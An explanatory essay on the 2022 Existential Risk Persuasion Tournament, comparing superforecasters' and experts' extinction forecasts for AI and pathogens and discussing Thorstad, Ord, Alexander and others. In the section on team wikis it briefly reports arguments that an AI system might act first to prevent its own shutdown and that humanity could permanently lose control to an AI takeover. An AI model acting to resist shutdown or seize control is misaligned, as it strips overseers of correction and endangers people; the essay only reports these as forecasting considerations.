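# David Thorstad and the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament: what superforecasters' low estimates of AI extinction show

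## The tournament: its design, the gap on AI, and how few minds changed

The philosopher David Thorstad argues on his blog, Reflective Altruism, that effective altruists exaggerate existential risks, which are risks of human extinction or of some other permanent loss of humanity's potential. Effective altruism is a movement whose members use evidence and reasoning to look for the best ways to help others. Thorstad has drawn on a 2022 forecasting tournament in which forecasters with excellent records put the chance that artificial intelligence (AI) will wipe out humanity by 2100 at well under one percent, while AI specialists put it several times higher.

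The Forecasting Research Institute, which the economist Ezra Karger runs with Josh Rosenberg and the psychologist Philip Tetlock, held the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) online from June to October 2022 with 169 participants. Karger said in *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (Rodriguez and Harris 2024) that the best-known numbers before then came from one person, the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord, who published a table of personal estimates in *The Precipice*. Other estimates existed, but their definitions of "AI risk" ranged from annoyance to extinction. The Institute spent about six months on wording. In the XPT, a catastrophe means the death of at least 10% of humanity within five years, and extinction includes any fall in the world's population below 5,000. Ord's numbers are for existential catastrophe, which is broader than extinction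 because it also covers futures where humanity survives but its prospects are destroyed. A catastrophe in the XPT's sense need not be existential, since humanity could recover from it.

Karger and colleagues reported the results in a 2023 working paper of about 750 pages, *Forecasting Existential Risks*, and later in a much shorter journal article.

### Who took part

The Institute recruited 89 superforecasters and 80 experts. The working paper's breakdown of the experts adds up to 80, with 32 in AI, 15 generalists on long-run risk, 12 each in biological and nuclear risk, and 9 in climate. Some summaries, including the one Hadshar wrote with the Institute, swap the totals for superforecasters and experts.

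A superforecaster is someone with a record of unusually accurate forecasts, mostly on geopolitical and economic questions that resolve within a couple of years, such as who will win a foreign election or what the price of gold will be. Williams explains in *What do XPT results tell us about biorisk?* that the Institute worked with the company Good Judgment Inc. to find the superforecasters for the tournament. Each had either earned the label in an earlier study or finished near the top of a later short-range tournament.

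The Institute recruited experts by writing to existential-risk organisations, university departments and company laboratories, and by advertising on blogs and Twitter. About 500 people applied, and analysts selected from them based on publications and work history. The experts ranged from well-published AI researchers to graduate students, who made up more than half of the biorisk experts. Karger calls the group a convenience sample. In it, 42% had been to an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters.

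Self-selection may have biased the estimates in either direction. Three superforecasters told Karger that they would not take part because they thought the experts were just wrong about these dangers, so those who did join may worry more than their peers. The most alarmed experts may have preferred to spend the fifty hours reducing the risks.

### Four stages, and how to pay for a forecast about 2100

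Everyone had to estimate the chances of catastrophe and extinction by 2030, 2050 and 2100. Each person also received a random selection from 45 shorter-run questions, on topics such as the cost of the largest AI training run. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* uses a different counting method and gives a total of 172 questions, of which 38 now have known outcomes.

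In the first stage, participants forecast in private. In the second, they joined teams made up entirely of superforecasters or entirely of experts from every field, and revised their forecasts after discussion. The organisers then merged the teams so that superforecasters and experts argued with each other in the third stage. In the fourth, participants read the other teams' forecasts and could revise their own once more. Participants explained their forecasts in writing throughout, producing more than five million words in all, and each team compiled a wiki page with the best arguments for its median forecast and for higher and lower figures.

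The organisers kept one topic, biological risk, out of these discussions because they feared that a long debate on how a pathogen might kill everyone could itself be dangerous. They asked about biological catastrophe and extinction only in surveys before and after the tournament.

Paying people for accuracy is easy when the answer arrives soon. The Institute put money in escrow for bonuses in 2024 and 2030 and used a proper scoring rule, a formula under which forecasters expect to do best by reporting what they really believe. This breaks down for forecasts about 2100, and nobody could collect a bonus for correctly predicting extinction. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022) had noted a few months earlier, in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, that feedback on accuracy comes slowly in this field and that good short-run proxies are hard to find.

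The XPT therefore rewarded intersubjective accuracy, which is how well a forecaster predicts other people's forecasts. On each long-range question, participants gave their own probability and guessed what the superforecasters and the experts in the field would each say. Their payment depended on the two guesses.

Suppose Anna and Ben both believe that AI has a 5% chance of causing extinction by 2100. Anna guesses that the superforecasters' median will be 2% and the experts' 5%. Ben guesses 0.5% and 4%. The medians turn out to be 0.4% and 3%. If the penalty is the sum of the squared errors in percentage points, Anna's is 1.6² + 2² = 6.56 and Ben's is 0.1² + 1² = 1.01. Ben earns more, although he and Anna believe the risk from AI is the same. If the true risk is 5%, their own estimate was closer to the truth than either panel's median, but this kind of score can't measure that.

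The argument for the method is that people asked to predict a careful panel's answer will largely try to work out the right answer, since a careful panel should reach it. This depends on the panel. Karger says that someone predicting the answer of a random passer-by in New York might do best to say 50%. The method has some experimental support. Karger and colleagues split 1,500 members of the public into three groups, paying one for accuracy, another for predicting a panel of superforecasters, and the third nothing for accuracy. The first two groups did about equally well, and both beat the third. But those questions were resolved within a short time, and nobody has yet been able to run the comparison over decades.

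The famous medians come from participants' own stated beliefs, which they were not paid for. Karger says the Institute's report mainly uses these beliefs. Hadshar does describe the long-range forecasts as incentivised, and in a sense they were.

The Institute also paid for persuasion. Teammates voted on who had written the most useful comments and explanations, and the winners received cash prizes.

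### The medians

The table gives each group's median forecast for 2100. The totals come from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*, the AI figures from Hadshar, and the pathogen figures from Williams. Except in the totals, "experts" means people forecasting on their own field or, for causes humans do not control, such as asteroids, the closest equivalent.

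| Outcome by 2100 | Experts | Superforecasters | Experts' figure as a multiple |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe, any cause | 20% | 9% | 2.2 |
| Extinction, any cause | 6% | 1% | 6 |
| Catastrophe from AI | 12% | 2.13% | 5.6 |
| Extinction from AI | 3% | 0.38% | 7.9 |
| Extinction from nuclear weapons | 0.55% | 0.074% | 7.4 |
| Catastrophe from engineered pathogens | 3% | 0.8% | 3.8 |
| Extinction from engineered pathogens | 1% | 0.01% | 100 |
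| Catastrophe from natural pathogens | 0.85% | 1% | 0.9 |
| Extinction from causes outside human control | 0.004% | 0.0043% | 0.9 |

About 30 AI experts and 88 superforecasters stand behind the AI rows. The pathogen rows are shakier, since only seven biorisk experts answered the closing survey. (Later in the interview Karger gives 6% and 1% for extinction from AI. Those are the figures for all causes together.)

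The experts and superforecasters were furthest apart on AI in percentage points, but their gap on engineered pathogens was far larger as a ratio. Which measure matters depends on the use. A cost-benefit calculation multiplies the probability of a catastrophe by the size of the loss, so a tenfold disagreement about the probability becomes a tenfold disagreement about the expected loss. Someone who wants to keep the risk of catastrophe below 5% will care more that the experts' figure for AI is above 5% and the superforecasters' is below it.

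The bottom rows show that experts don't simply see more danger everywhere, so that can't explain the gap on AI. The two groups gave almost identical estimates for asteroids and similar risks, where the historical record supplies a base rate, and the superforecasters were slightly more worried about natural pandemics. The superforecasters also took AI seriously compared with the other risks. They thought a nuclear catastrophe was about twice as likely as one from AI (4% against 2.13%), but that extinction from AI was about five times as likely as extinction from nuclear war. When the Institute asked where an extra $10,000 or a hundred new researchers should go, both groups gave AI the largest share.

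Disagreement about how fast AI will improve explains only part of the gap. The experts' median date for an advanced AI system, defined in the question by a long list of capabilities, was 2046, and the superforecasters' was 2060. They differed much more on what would follow. AI experts gave a 25% chance that the world economy would grow by more than 15% in some year before 2100, while superforecasters gave 2% to 3%. In a survey after the tournament, participants gave estimates on the assumption that artificial general intelligence, here AI cheap and capable enough to substitute fully for human labour, had arrived by 2070. Among those who answered, the superforecasters' median for extinction by 2100 rose from 0.225% to 1%, and the AI experts' rose from 2% to 6%, six times the superforecasters' figure.

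The team wikis give an idea of the remaining dispute, though the arguments on either side don't provide a base rate for AI extinction. Forecasters with low estimates stressed the logistical difficulty of killing everyone, including millions of people in remote places whom an AI system would have little reason to pursue. They also expected people to defend themselves and to keep such systems away from critical infrastructure. Those with high estimates answered that people would hand over control anyway for the sake of efficiency, that a system might act first to prevent its own shutdown, and that it might need to succeed only once.

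A more basic worry about all these numbers is that people may not be able to tell 1% from one in a million when they state a probability. The Institute put the same questions to several hundred members of the public, whose medians were 2% for extinction from AI and 5% for extinction from any cause. It then showed them a list of unlikely events with known probabilities, such as death by lightning, and asked again. The median for AI fell to one in 30 million. When the researchers removed the rarest events from the list, several respondents picked the lowest number left, so the second answer may be no better than the first. Nobody ran this test on the superforecasters or the experts. An Institute employee, writing in a personal capacity, guessed that it would affect them less. That is plausible, but the public's median fell by a factor of several hundred thousand, so even a much smaller effect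 could be large.

### How little the groups moved

Between the first and last stages, the AI experts' median forecast for extinction from AI by 2100 fell from 6% to 3%, while the superforecasters' fell from 0.5% to 0.38%. The gap shrank from 5.5 to about 2.6 percentage points, entirely because the experts lowered their forecasts, as the superforecasters moved slightly further away from them. The experts' median was still about eight times the superforecasters', down from twelve times. Karger puts the p-value for this convergence below 0.05 if the forecasts are treated as independent, but advises against relying on it, because news about AI during those months could have moved people as easily as their opponents did. Karger sums up persuasion as "largely a wash". According to the Forecasting Research Institute, few people changed their minds even among the most active participants, so a lack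 of effort by the rest cannot fully explain why so few did.

Dropouts make it harder to measure how much people changed their minds. About half of the experts left before the end, compared with 19% of the superforecasters. The final AI medians are based on more people than finished the tournament, so they must include the last forecasts of some who had left and could no longer be persuaded. Karger considers this a big problem for measuring changes of mind but a small one for the medians themselves, and suspects that those who left would not have changed their forecasts much.

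In the pathogen surveys, by comparison, the superforecasters' median estimates of extinction risk fell about tenfold between the opening survey and the closing one, even though the organisers had kept these questions out of the debate. Estimates this small can shift without anyone being persuaded.

People with higher intersubjective accuracy, meaning those who were better at predicting others' forecasts, gave lower risks from every source and within both groups, but there are reasons to doubt that this supports the low forecasts. The median for extinction from AI was 0.088% among the best-scoring fifth of superforecasters. It was 0.24% among the best-scoring fifth of AI experts, which is below the figure for superforecasters as a whole, but that group had only five people. Superforecasters outscored experts overall only because they were better at predicting other superforecasters, a small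 community whose members have discussed forecasts with one another for years. The two groups were about equally good at predicting experts. People who think the risk is 20% will also probably assume that others come some way towards their view, and so guess too high. They would then score badly even if they were right about AI.

The working paper left unresolved why the two groups' estimates failed to converge. A textbook Bayesian treats another careful person's estimate as evidence. If superforecasters at 0.4% learn that thirty specialists are near 3%, and can find no silly mistake behind that number, they should raise their estimate at least a little, and the specialists should lower theirs.

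Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, suggest an answer. They propose that participants were boundedly rational and looked for evidence that confirmed what they already thought, and that this became easier "as the risks of embarrassing accuracy feedback receded", since a bad forecast about 2100 won't be exposed as quickly as one about next year. As support, they report that the people most worried about AI made extreme forecasts for the long range but not for the short, and overestimated how worried others were about the long range.

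The second finding is the better evidence. The first is also what one would expect from someone who sincerely believes that AI progress is exponential, because the early part of an exponential curve looks much like a flat line. Karger made a similar point to Rodriguez and Harris about why short-run questions separated the two camps so poorly. Both findings concern the worried side, so they do little to explain why the superforecasters didn't change their minds.

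Some of the causes may have been more mundane. Karger, who read the exchanges as they happened, found some of them excellent and others like two ten-year-olds arguing about something neither understood. In one type of exchange, an expert would cite Ord's book, a superforecaster would reply that this was one philosopher's opinion, and neither would get any further. The debate took place in comment threads, with no calls and no moderator to work out where two people really differed. One participant recalled that by the time the superforecasters and experts met, they had been taking part for months, and no rule required them to post. Another waited more than a week for replies and by then had forgotten the details of the question.

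## What Thorstad takes the result to mean

Thorstad used the tournament in an argument about biological risk. According to JWS, a commenter who replied to him on the Effective Altruism Forum under *Exaggerating the risks (Part 13)*, Part 11 of that series cites the superforecasters' median estimate of the risk of extinction from engineered pathogens, which fell from 0.1% before the tournament to 0.01% after it. Applying his views to the AI medians is an inference from his wider case against high risk estimates.

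He makes that case in the blog series "Exaggerating the risks". *Blog update* (Thorstad 2024) lists four parts on climate, three on a report by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith about AI systems that seek power, and nine on biology. Thorstad shares many assumptions with the people he criticises. He says he wants to show how someone with a broadly consequentialist outlook, who judges actions by their results, can reject longtermism, the view that we should weigh effects on the far future heavily, or most heavily, in deciding what to do now.

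### The case against Ord's 1 in 30

Ord puts the chance of an existential catastrophe from an engineered pandemic at 1 in 30 over about a century. Thorstad (2023) responds in *Exaggerating the risks (Part 13)* that effective altruists often stress how many people might live in the future, but rarely how small a probability can be. The chance of an existential catastrophe from a given cause might be 10⁻⁵, 10⁻²⁰ or even 10⁻⁵⁰. He adds that most specialists in biosecurity and public health doubt that the risk is anywhere near 1 in 30. He concludes that Ord must give readers unusually strong arguments, because "extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence", and looks for them in Ord's chapter.

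In discussing laboratory accidents, Ord describes experiments that made the H5N1 flu virus transmissible between ferrets, and lists escapes of pathogens from secure laboratories. Thorstad accepts all of this but asks how it supports an estimate of 1 in 30. A thousand-page report on such research, commissioned by the US government in 2014, modelled at most 80 million deaths. That is about 1% of humanity, a tenth of the tournament's threshold for a catastrophe.

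Ord describes a Soviet bioweapons programme with 9,000 scientists and more than 20 tons of smallpox and of plague. Thorstad objects that Ord leaves out how badly the programme went, and quotes a bioweapons expert who concluded that in twenty years it never produced a weapon that would have changed the outcome of a battle. Ord also suggests that states might build a pathogen that threatens everyone, as a deterrent. Thorstad replies that this needs more than a sentence of argument, since states already have nuclear weapons, which they can aim at particular targets.

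Ord's last argument is that biotechnology is getting cheaper, so more people will be able to misuse it, and some of them may want to kill everyone. His example is Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese cult that carried out nerve-gas attacks in the 1990s. Thorstad denies that the cult wanted to destroy humanity. Even if it did, he says, the example would show only that a group had the motive, and Ord needed to show that such a group will soon have the means.

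This is effective as a review of one chapter. Ord's facts make a large accident or attack believable, and Thorstad is right that they don't produce the number 1 in 30. But showing that an estimate is poorly supported doesn't show that the true figure is much lower, and for that Thorstad depends on his starting point. Steven Byrnes, another commenter, challenged that starting point using Thorstad's treatment of natural pandemics. Thorstad had said that nobody believes 10,000 repeats of COVID-19 would include an existential catastrophe. Byrnes answered that Thorstad should imagine repeating "a natural pandemic", since some could be far deadlier than COVID-19. He also pointed out that Ord's estimate covers the technology of 2085, for which nobody can have data yet.

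The tournament's figures for natural pandemics don't help Thorstad's case against Ord. Thorstad says that Ord offers almost no support for putting the existential risk from natural pandemics at 1 in 10,000, and that most events carry risks far below that. Williams gives the closing medians for extinction from natural pathogens as 0.0018% among superforecasters, or about 1 in 55,000, and 0.01% among biorisk experts, the same as Ord's figure. Extinction is a narrower outcome than existential catastrophe, so the superforecasters may have been closer to Ord than the sixfold difference suggests. Ord's reasoning may still be thin, but anyone who cites superforecasters against his 1 in 30 estimate should also accept that they came fairly close to his estimate for natural pandemics.

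### Ord's 10% for AI

Hadshar compares the tournament's forecasts with Ord's 10% estimate of the risk from AI. Ord's figure is 26 times the superforecasters' 0.38% and a little over three times the AI experts' 3%, but the numbers measure different things.

The difference in dates matters little. Ord's century ends around 2120, and the tournament's questions covered the period to 2100. If the risk were the same every year, extending the superforecasters' estimate to a full hundred years would raise it to about 0.49%, and Ord's figure would still be 20 times as high. The AI experts' 3% would become 3.8%.

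The difference in outcomes could matter much more, because Ord's figure includes AI takeovers that people survive. The superforecasters stressed the difficulty of killing everyone in remote places, but these takeovers wouldn't require that. The medians for catastrophe don't set an upper limit on the probability they would give such takeovers, because humanity could permanently lose control without a tenth of people dying within five years. The different definitions therefore account for some of the factor of 20, but measuring how much would require asking the superforecasters directly about existential catastrophe.

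Thorstad's writing on AI follows the same pattern as his reply to Ord on pathogens. In one paper, he argues that poorly supported assumptions about growth underlie the singularity hypothesis, the idea that AI systems able to improve themselves will quickly become far more intelligent than people. In another, he examines theorems meant to show that many kinds of artificial agent would seek power, and finds five problems with the leading ones. If those are the best arguments for a high estimate and they fail, he would presumably say that 10% is unsupported, and that the superforecasters' median is roughly what to expect from careful people who haven't been given a good argument for a higher number.

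Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, gives the exact strength of evidence Ord would need. The odds after the evidence are the odds before it multiplied by the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false. The table shows the ratio needed to reach Ord's estimates from several starting points.

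| Starting probability | Ord's estimate | Likelihood ratio needed |
|---|---|---|
| 10⁻¹⁰, one of Thorstad's examples of a small risk | 1 in 30, engineered pandemics | about 340 million |
| 0.01%, superforecasters | 1 in 30, engineered pandemics | about 345 |
| 1%, biorisk experts | 1 in 30, engineered pandemics | 3.4 |
| 0.38%, superforecasters | 10%, AI | 29 |
| 3%, AI experts | 10%, AI | 3.6 |

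The forecasters had already heard many of the arguments, so their medians aren't true starting points, and the table doesn't account for the differences in outcome and date, but it does give a sense of how strong the evidence would need to be. A ratio of 340 million would be extraordinary evidence. A ratio of 29 is high for a philosophical argument, but a good medical test can supply it. The slogan about extraordinary claims works best for someone who already thinks the risk is minute, and the superforecasters didn't think that about AI.

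### Which experts are sceptical?

Thorstad's argument about biological risk relies on expert opinion, but the tournament's biorisk experts were far more worried than the superforecasters. Their median estimate for extinction from engineered pathogens was 1%, the low end of the 1% to 3.3% range that Thorstad attributes to leading effective altruists and considers too high. The effective altruists' figures, however, are for existential catastrophe rather than extinction.

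In the comments, JWS, a self-described fan of Thorstad's work, complained that Part 11 gives the fall in the superforecasters' median to 0.01% but not the simultaneous rise in the experts' median from 0.7% to 1%. Thorstad had called it "uncontroversial" that most experts are deeply sceptical of Ord's estimate. JWS asked how he could know that without counting them, and whether a gap between 1% and 3.3% amounts to deep scepticism. Another commenter, ClimateDoc, had looked up the evidence in Part 10 and found two papers with seven authors in total, plus a panel of four experts convened by one of those authors.

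The complaint about selective citation is fair, if JWS describes Part 11 correctly. But the rise in the biorisk experts' median from 0.7% to 1% means very little. Williams counts 14 of these experts in the opening survey and seven in the closing one, so departures alone could have raised the median.

Thorstad's use of his own experts has a different weakness, because the passages he quotes contain no probability of extinction. Catherine Jefferson and colleagues, whose study of synthetic biology he cites, wrote that a bioterrorist attack would probably use an imperfect strain and crude methods, and so would probably kill far fewer people than the popular scenarios suggest. Someone could agree with all of this and still put the chance of extinction by 2100 at 1%, since a 1% chance also means that extinction probably won't happen. Peeter Laas, a commenter with a doctorate in gene technology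 who spent 13 years on a European government's advisory board, did go further. He could not see the existential risk getting anywhere near 1% unless work on countermeasures spread dangerous agents to more laboratories.

The experts' other forecasts give Thorstad better support. He says he has had trouble getting effective altruists to tell him what the biological threat is supposed to be. Williams reports that the biorisk experts' median forecast for the number of biological attacks killing more than 100,000 people by 2050 was zero, both for states and for other groups. The superforecasters expected slightly more, at 0.15 attacks by states and 0.038 by other groups. They also gave the higher number for laboratory escapes that kill more than 1,000 people. So the experts were far more worried than the superforecasters about extinction, but no more worried about several of the ways it might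 begin. Williams suggests that the forecasters may not have connected their answers, or that the experts had other routes in mind, such as an AI system releasing a pathogen. The experts could also have placed most of the danger after 2050. Still, it is reasonable to doubt a 1% estimate if the people who hold it can't break it down into steps.

The other common reason to discount the experts is their connection with effective altruism, which might explain the gap. Vasco Grilo, who had cross-posted Thorstad's article to the forum, raised this in reply to ClimateDoc, noting that 42% of the experts had been to a meetup.

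It could explain much of it. Suppose that 42 of 100 experts have been to a meetup, and that all 42 give estimates above the group's median. The 50 experts below the median must then all come from the other 58. The group's median would be higher than the estimates of 86% of those 58 experts, whose own median might be far lower. This is the extreme case, but it shows that a minority of 42% can move a median a long way. The experts' agreement with superforecasters about asteroids does not count against this explanation, because Ord also thinks natural risks are tiny and technological ones large. A group influenced by his book would give this pattern of answers.

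On the other hand, people who conclude that AI might kill everyone have an obvious reason to go to a meetup where others share that worry. If the worry came first, attendance is little evidence either way about whether it is justified. The 42% also covers all the experts, and the share among the AI specialists may have been higher or lower. It would be more informative to compare the forecasts of attenders and non-attenders within each field. If the non-attenders among the AI experts were also near 3%, the objection would be much weaker. If they were near 0.4%, the tournament would look more like a dispute between people inside and outside a particular movement than one between specialists and generalists.

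This objection gives Thorstad a reason to set aside the tournament's experts, but it supports little else, because a handful of authors and a panel of four can't represent the profession either.

### Is 0.38% small?

Even if the superforecasters are right, a 0.38% chance that nearly everyone dies is large. With today's population of about eight billion, it means about 30 million expected deaths. That chance is also nearly 90 times the probability the superforecasters gave to extinction from asteroids and other causes outside human control.

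Longtermists also count the people who might live later. The blogger Bentham's Bulldog (2025), in *Contra Thorstad on the Mathematics of Existential Risks*, uses 10⁵² future people as an example. If that many lives are at stake, removing a thousandth of the superforecasters' 0.38% would be worth about 4 × 10⁴⁶ lives in expectation. A starting estimate of 3% or 10% would make the result larger, but reducing the risk would beat every other use of the money even at 0.38%. On this view, Thorstad could be right that the risk is exaggerated and still be wrong about priorities, because any nontrivial probability is enough. Participants in the debate call this argument the "nontrivial probability gambit".

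Thorstad objects that anyone who needs a claim to have a nontrivial probability has to argue for that probability. A claim can be coherent, and defended by clever people, and still deserve a probability of 10⁻²⁰. This objection is weak against the extinction forecast itself, because the superforecasters did give extinction a nontrivial probability. It is stronger against the calculation's other assumption, that humanity will have a very long future if it survives this century.

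His paper "High risk, low reward" concerns that second assumption. In a simple version of its model, humanity faces the same risk of extinction, r, in every century, and each century it survives has the value v. The expected value of the future, counting this century, is then

v(1 − r) + v(1 − r)² + v(1 − r)³ + … = v(1 − r)/r.

Now suppose we remove a fraction f of this century's risk and leave the risk in later centuries unchanged. The chance of surviving this century rises by f × r. Surviving it is worth v for the century itself plus v(1 − r)/r for everything after, which adds up to v/r. The gain is therefore f × r × v/r, or f × v. Because r cancels out, even eliminating this century's risk is worth no more than one century of human life.

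With the tournament's medians, this model gives removing AI risk a similar value for both groups, even though their estimates of AI extinction differ by a factor of eight. The superforecasters put extinction from all causes at 1%, of which AI makes up 0.38 percentage points, so removing the AI risk is worth 0.38 of a century. The experts put the total at 6%, with 3 points from AI, so for them it is worth half a century. The values are close because people who expect more danger now also expect a shorter future to save. This calculation assumes that the medians can be added and treats the years to 2100 as a full century.

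To recover astronomical values, longtermists need what Thorstad calls the time of perils hypothesis, that risk is high now but will fall to a very low level and stay there. He examines several arguments for it, including ones based on humanity's spread into space and its growing wisdom, and finds them inconclusive.

The philosopher Richard Chappell thinks that to reach his conclusion, Thorstad would need to show that the hypothesis has a negligible chance of being true, and that pointing out gaps in the arguments for it doesn't do that. If the chance is modest, the enormous value of the future if the hypothesis is true will dominate the calculation, however likely Thorstad's gloomier model is to be right.

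In a reply on the Effective Altruism Forum to a "Richard", presumably Chappell, Thorstad says that everyone worth talking to already understands this. He doesn't publish his own probability for the hypothesis because his papers don't give adequate grounds for one, and a referee would object to a figure like 10⁻¹⁰⁰. He calls the arguments inconclusive and leaves readers to decide how improbable that makes the conclusion. He says most of his academic readers are already more doubtful than he is. One journal editor rejected his paper on power-seeking because the arguments it criticised seemed too poor to deserve a rebuttal. He would rather his critics argued about the probabilities than accused him of an elementary mistake about uncertainty.

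Chappell's logic is stronger. Readers who still think the time of perils hypothesis has a 1% chance of being true after reading Thorstad's paper have no new reason to abandon longtermism, at least if they are willing to follow expected values wherever they lead. Suppose that surviving this century would be worth a million centuries if the hypothesis is true. Eliminating the superforecasters' 0.38% risk of AI extinction would then be worth 3,800 centuries, or 38 after allowing for the 99% chance that the hypothesis is false. If the hypothesis had a probability of 10⁻¹⁰ instead of 1%, the same calculation would give about 20 minutes, which is far too little to matter.

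Thorstad is right, though, that this makes everything depend on the 1% figure, and that "it can't be lower than that" is no argument for it. Reluctance to publish numbers is normal in a philosophy journal, but here it leaves the main point of disagreement unstated. The superforecasters' estimate for 2100 can't settle that disagreement, because it covers the risk in this century and the dispute is about all the centuries after it.

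## Scott Alexander and others on whether to defer to the superforecasters

People who put the risk of extinction from AI far above 3% face a more immediate problem, because neither group in the tournament agreed with them. Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, put it at 33%. In July 2023 he asked in *The Extinction Tournament* whether he should change his mind because of the results.

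### Alexander's essay

Alexander starts with the puzzle of why the tournament didn't produce the consensus its organisers had hoped for on how dangerous each risk is. He also points out how extreme the questions were. By his figures, the Mongol conquests and the Black Death each killed about a fifth of humanity, but over decades, so it is unclear whether anything in recorded history would meet the tournament's definition of a catastrophe.

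The simplest explanation for the superforecasters' low estimates would be that they don't expect artificial general intelligence (AGI) this century. But they gave it a 75% chance of existing by 2100, as Alexander notes. (The question was whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom would say that it existed. If he was unavailable, five people who knew his work well would vote.)

Alexander also couldn't use his usual reasons for disagreeing with experts, such as that they have bad incentives or don't understand probability. The Institute had paid the participants, and about half of them had excellent forecasting records. He wrote that the study "could have been deliberately designed to make me sweat".

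Alexander still doubts how well the participants understood the subject. He says that many of them hadn't come across the arguments for AI extinction before, and that a couple of months of discussion, mixed in with many other questions, was too little time to absorb them. He suggests that some of the "AI experts" might have been people who make robot arms. When he heard the superforecasters' reasons, they were ones he had long thought were bad. Peter McCluskey, a superforecaster who took part and is worried about AI, had described teammates who thought recent progress was hype, and one who saw a great mystery in how an AI could understand causality. The tournament took place in the summer of 2022, before ChatGPT came out, so the forecasts may also be out of date.

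The objection that forecasters were unfamiliar with the subject is stronger against the superforecasters than against the experts. In the Institute's survey, 44% of the experts had spent more than 200 hours in the previous year working directly on existential risk, compared with 11% of the superforecasters. The 44% covers experts in every field, but those in AI included well-published researchers from leading laboratories, and the AI experts' median estimate was still only an eleventh of Alexander's.

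Alexander then asks what it would mean to be forced to update. You could take the inside view and keep your estimate if your reasons still seem strong to you, or take the outside view and treat yourself as one more fallible forecaster whose reasons deserve no special weight. Someone who relies only on the inside view cannot explain why a passenger who thinks he can land the plane better than the pilot, or a man who is sure the moon landings were a hoax, should doubt himself.

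As a compromise, Alexander considers acting on the outside view but still reporting your inside view, so that other people don't count the same evidence twice. If a hundred bloggers lowered their published estimates because of the tournament, a reader might mistake this for a hundred separate reasons to worry less.

Pilots are a poor comparison, though, because they land planes every day and find out at once whether they did it properly. Nobody has had that kind of practice at forecasting human extinction, so the case for deferring to superforecasters depends on how well their skill at other questions transfers to this one.

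### How good is their record?

The superforecasters became known through a forecasting contest run by IARPA, a research agency of the US intelligence services. AI Impacts' *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project* describes how Tetlock and the psychologist Barbara Mellers won it. They recruited thousands of volunteers online, picked the most accurate 2% each year, and had them work in teams the next year. A newspaper columnist later reported, based on a leak, that superforecasters had outperformed intelligence analysts who had access to secret information by about 30%.

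That figure compares forecasts that were combined in different ways, though people often cite it as proof that superforecasters do better than experts. The project combined its volunteers' forecasts with a specially designed algorithm, while the analysts traded in a prediction market with little activity. When the volunteers used a prediction market too, the two groups did about equally well. This is good evidence that combining forecasts carefully helps, but weak evidence that an individual superforecaster beats an individual specialist. In the XPT itself, the Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found superforecasters and experts about equal overall on the questions resolved so far.

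Another reason to listen to superforecasters is that their standing doesn't depend on AI being dangerous, while people who work on AI risk may owe their jobs and many of their friendships to the belief that it is. People who work on AI risk may also have entered the field because they were already worried. Superforecasters are probably less prone to this kind of groupthink, although they are a close community too. The argument from incentives has limits, since people who build AI for a living have an equally good reason to play down the danger.

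A stronger argument for deferring to the superforecasters is that the risk of extinction depends on war, weapons and politics as well as software, because an AI system would have to defeat or outlast billions of people. Superforecasters have spent years making predictions about these subjects, and AI researchers have no special knowledge of them.

But that experience is with short-range questions, and mostly with uncertain ones, where the probability was between 10% and 90%. Tetlock himself is pessimistic about anyone's ability to forecast more than a few years ahead. Scoring forecasts is also a slow way to detect errors about small probabilities. IARPA used the Brier score, which in its simplest form is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, counting 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Suppose that twenty unrelated events each have a true chance of 3%. The chance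 that none of them happens is 0.97²⁰, or 54%, and in that case a forecaster who said 0.38% every time gets a better score than one who correctly said 3%. It would take nearly 700 such questions before the better forecaster's expected lead was twice the standard error, so a superforecaster could habitually underestimate small risks for years without losing the title.

The superforecasters' record can't rule out that they round small probabilities down, but it doesn't show that they do. The AI experts have no better record with small probabilities. Some other forecasters with strong records, such as the group Samotsvety, are more worried about AI than the typical superforecaster.

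### What the participants remember

McCluskey says the organisers spread the discussion too thinly over 59 questions. Participants tried to persuade each other for nearly three months, but he thought most of the value came in the first couple of weeks. He would have preferred to concentrate on a few points of real disagreement, such as how suddenly AI would go from human to superhuman ability.

Other participants were harsher. One, whom the organisers apparently counted as a superforecaster, said only about a third of the team joined the discussion, and that one teammate believed humanity couldn't die out unless God decided to end the world. Another said around 20% participated actively, with only two or three people answering many of the questions. But a third superforecaster remembered a lot of discussion about AI, including specific routes to extinction, and said it hadn't changed people's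 minds.

The experts look little better in these accounts. A software engineer who had heard about the tournament through Alexander's blog was surprised to be accepted, and guessed that the organisers had classed him as an expert. A biologist went along with other people's forecasts on AI, having little to add. One sceptical participant thought that most of the people worried about AI had only a superficial understanding of machine learning. These are a few people's memories, and disappointed participants may be more likely to write comments. Still, they suggest that both medians mostly reflect what people believed when they arrived, though they don't indicate which way a better discussion would have moved the forecasts.

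The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz went further than Alexander in *AI #21: The Cup Overfloweth* (2023) and said he would update "essentially not at all". His main complaint was that the superforecasters' answers were inconsistent. They expected AGI by 2100, but they seemed to forecast global temperature as if AGI would make no difference to it. He compared this to the cartoon *Futurama*, in which people have built machines as smart as themselves and life goes on much as before. A reader replied that such a future is possible, because countries with safe and useful AI might still fail to agree on repairing the climate.

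The extinction forecasts support Mowshowitz better than the temperature forecast does. In the survey after the tournament, the superforecasters' median extinction risk from AI was 0.225% overall and 1% if AGI arrived by 2070. Someone who held both beliefs could give AGI by 2070 at most a 22.5% chance, because a higher chance would push the overall risk above 0.225%. Yet the superforecasters' median date for advanced AI was 2060. This isn't a clear contradiction, because the two questions defined the technology differently and a group's medians needn't be consistent in the way one person's beliefs should be. If it is a mistake, a 50% chance of AGI by 2070 would raise the overall risk to at least 0.5%, which is still far below 10%.

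### Percentages, odds and anchors

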